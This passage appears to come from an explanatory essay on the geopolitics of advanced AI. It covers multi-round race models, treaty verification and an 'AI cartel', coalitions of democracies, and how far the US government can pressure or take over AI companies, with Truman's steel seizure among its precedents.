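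Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with income from ordinary AI along the way. In one version, each country keeps to the same pace until somebody develops AGI. When c is 10 and each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, restraint is stable only if going slowly earns a country at least 1.6 points more per round than accelerating alone. When that chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 14 points. So restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. It also looks hard now, since AI companies probably earn more by moving quickly.

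The model treats the two countries as identical and assumes that they agree about the risks. But the United States is ahead, and the two governments may judge the danger very differently. The model also leaves out sabotage, which would reduce the gain from accelerating if it worked but might add to the cost.

### Negotiated limits and coalitions

A treaty that froze AI at its present level would favour the follower. If China is six months behind, it could catch up during the first six months of a freeze, and the United States would have given up its lead and gained only safety. Pimpale similarly thinks a leading country has no reason to sign a military treaty if only the follower gains. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would also be unstable, because either side could break it and race to superintelligence.

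Checking compliance would also be difficult. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to examine both sides' commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" whose standards would make military systems recognisable, perhaps through special hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. The cartel could make inspections easier, but it would not stop one member from pulling ahead.

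Aschenbrenner instead proposes that an alliance of democracies stay well ahead and use part of its lead to make AI safe, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If China is four to eight months behind, that delay would use up most or all of the lead.

Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country, because the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian. The coalition would be temporary and would set a date for renegotiating its rules, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each member's share of the votes would be fixed, so no country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens.

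A coalition could make dominance both more likely and safer. A country that built AGI alone might have to share it if others threatened war or cut off its chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to pressure. Forethought wants the coalition to give outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the AI or attack.

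### Governments and their own companies

A government might take over a leading company to use its AI, or to stop the company from becoming more powerful than the state. Forethought expects the government to step in if a private company is about to build AGI. Forethought prefers a planned public project, because a takeover in a crisis would be hasty and would probably leave other countries out.

The US government can already pressure AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful military uses of its models, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a risk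 to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The National Security Agency's reported request that Anthropic and OpenAI pause their cryptography research was milder, but shows that officials are also willing to intervene in what the companies study.

A full takeover would face legal obstacles. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could pass a new law, as it did in 1946 when it put nuclear technology under government control. But the government already owned that technology, having paid for the bomb and run the project, whereas AI belongs to private companies, and the government would need their staff to keep working.

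With enough warning, the government could almost certainly stop a company, because the company's data centres and power supplies would be within its reach. If AI progress became very fast, the government's reliance on voluntary reporting would be a bigger obstacle to stopping the company than the law would be.

However, state control would make foreign rivals less secure. A company with AGI would have to build or acquire military power, while the American government already has it. If the government took over the company, it would prevent corporate dominance, but it would also combine the best AI with the world's most powerful armed forces. China would then have more reason to fear an attack and less time to negotiate.
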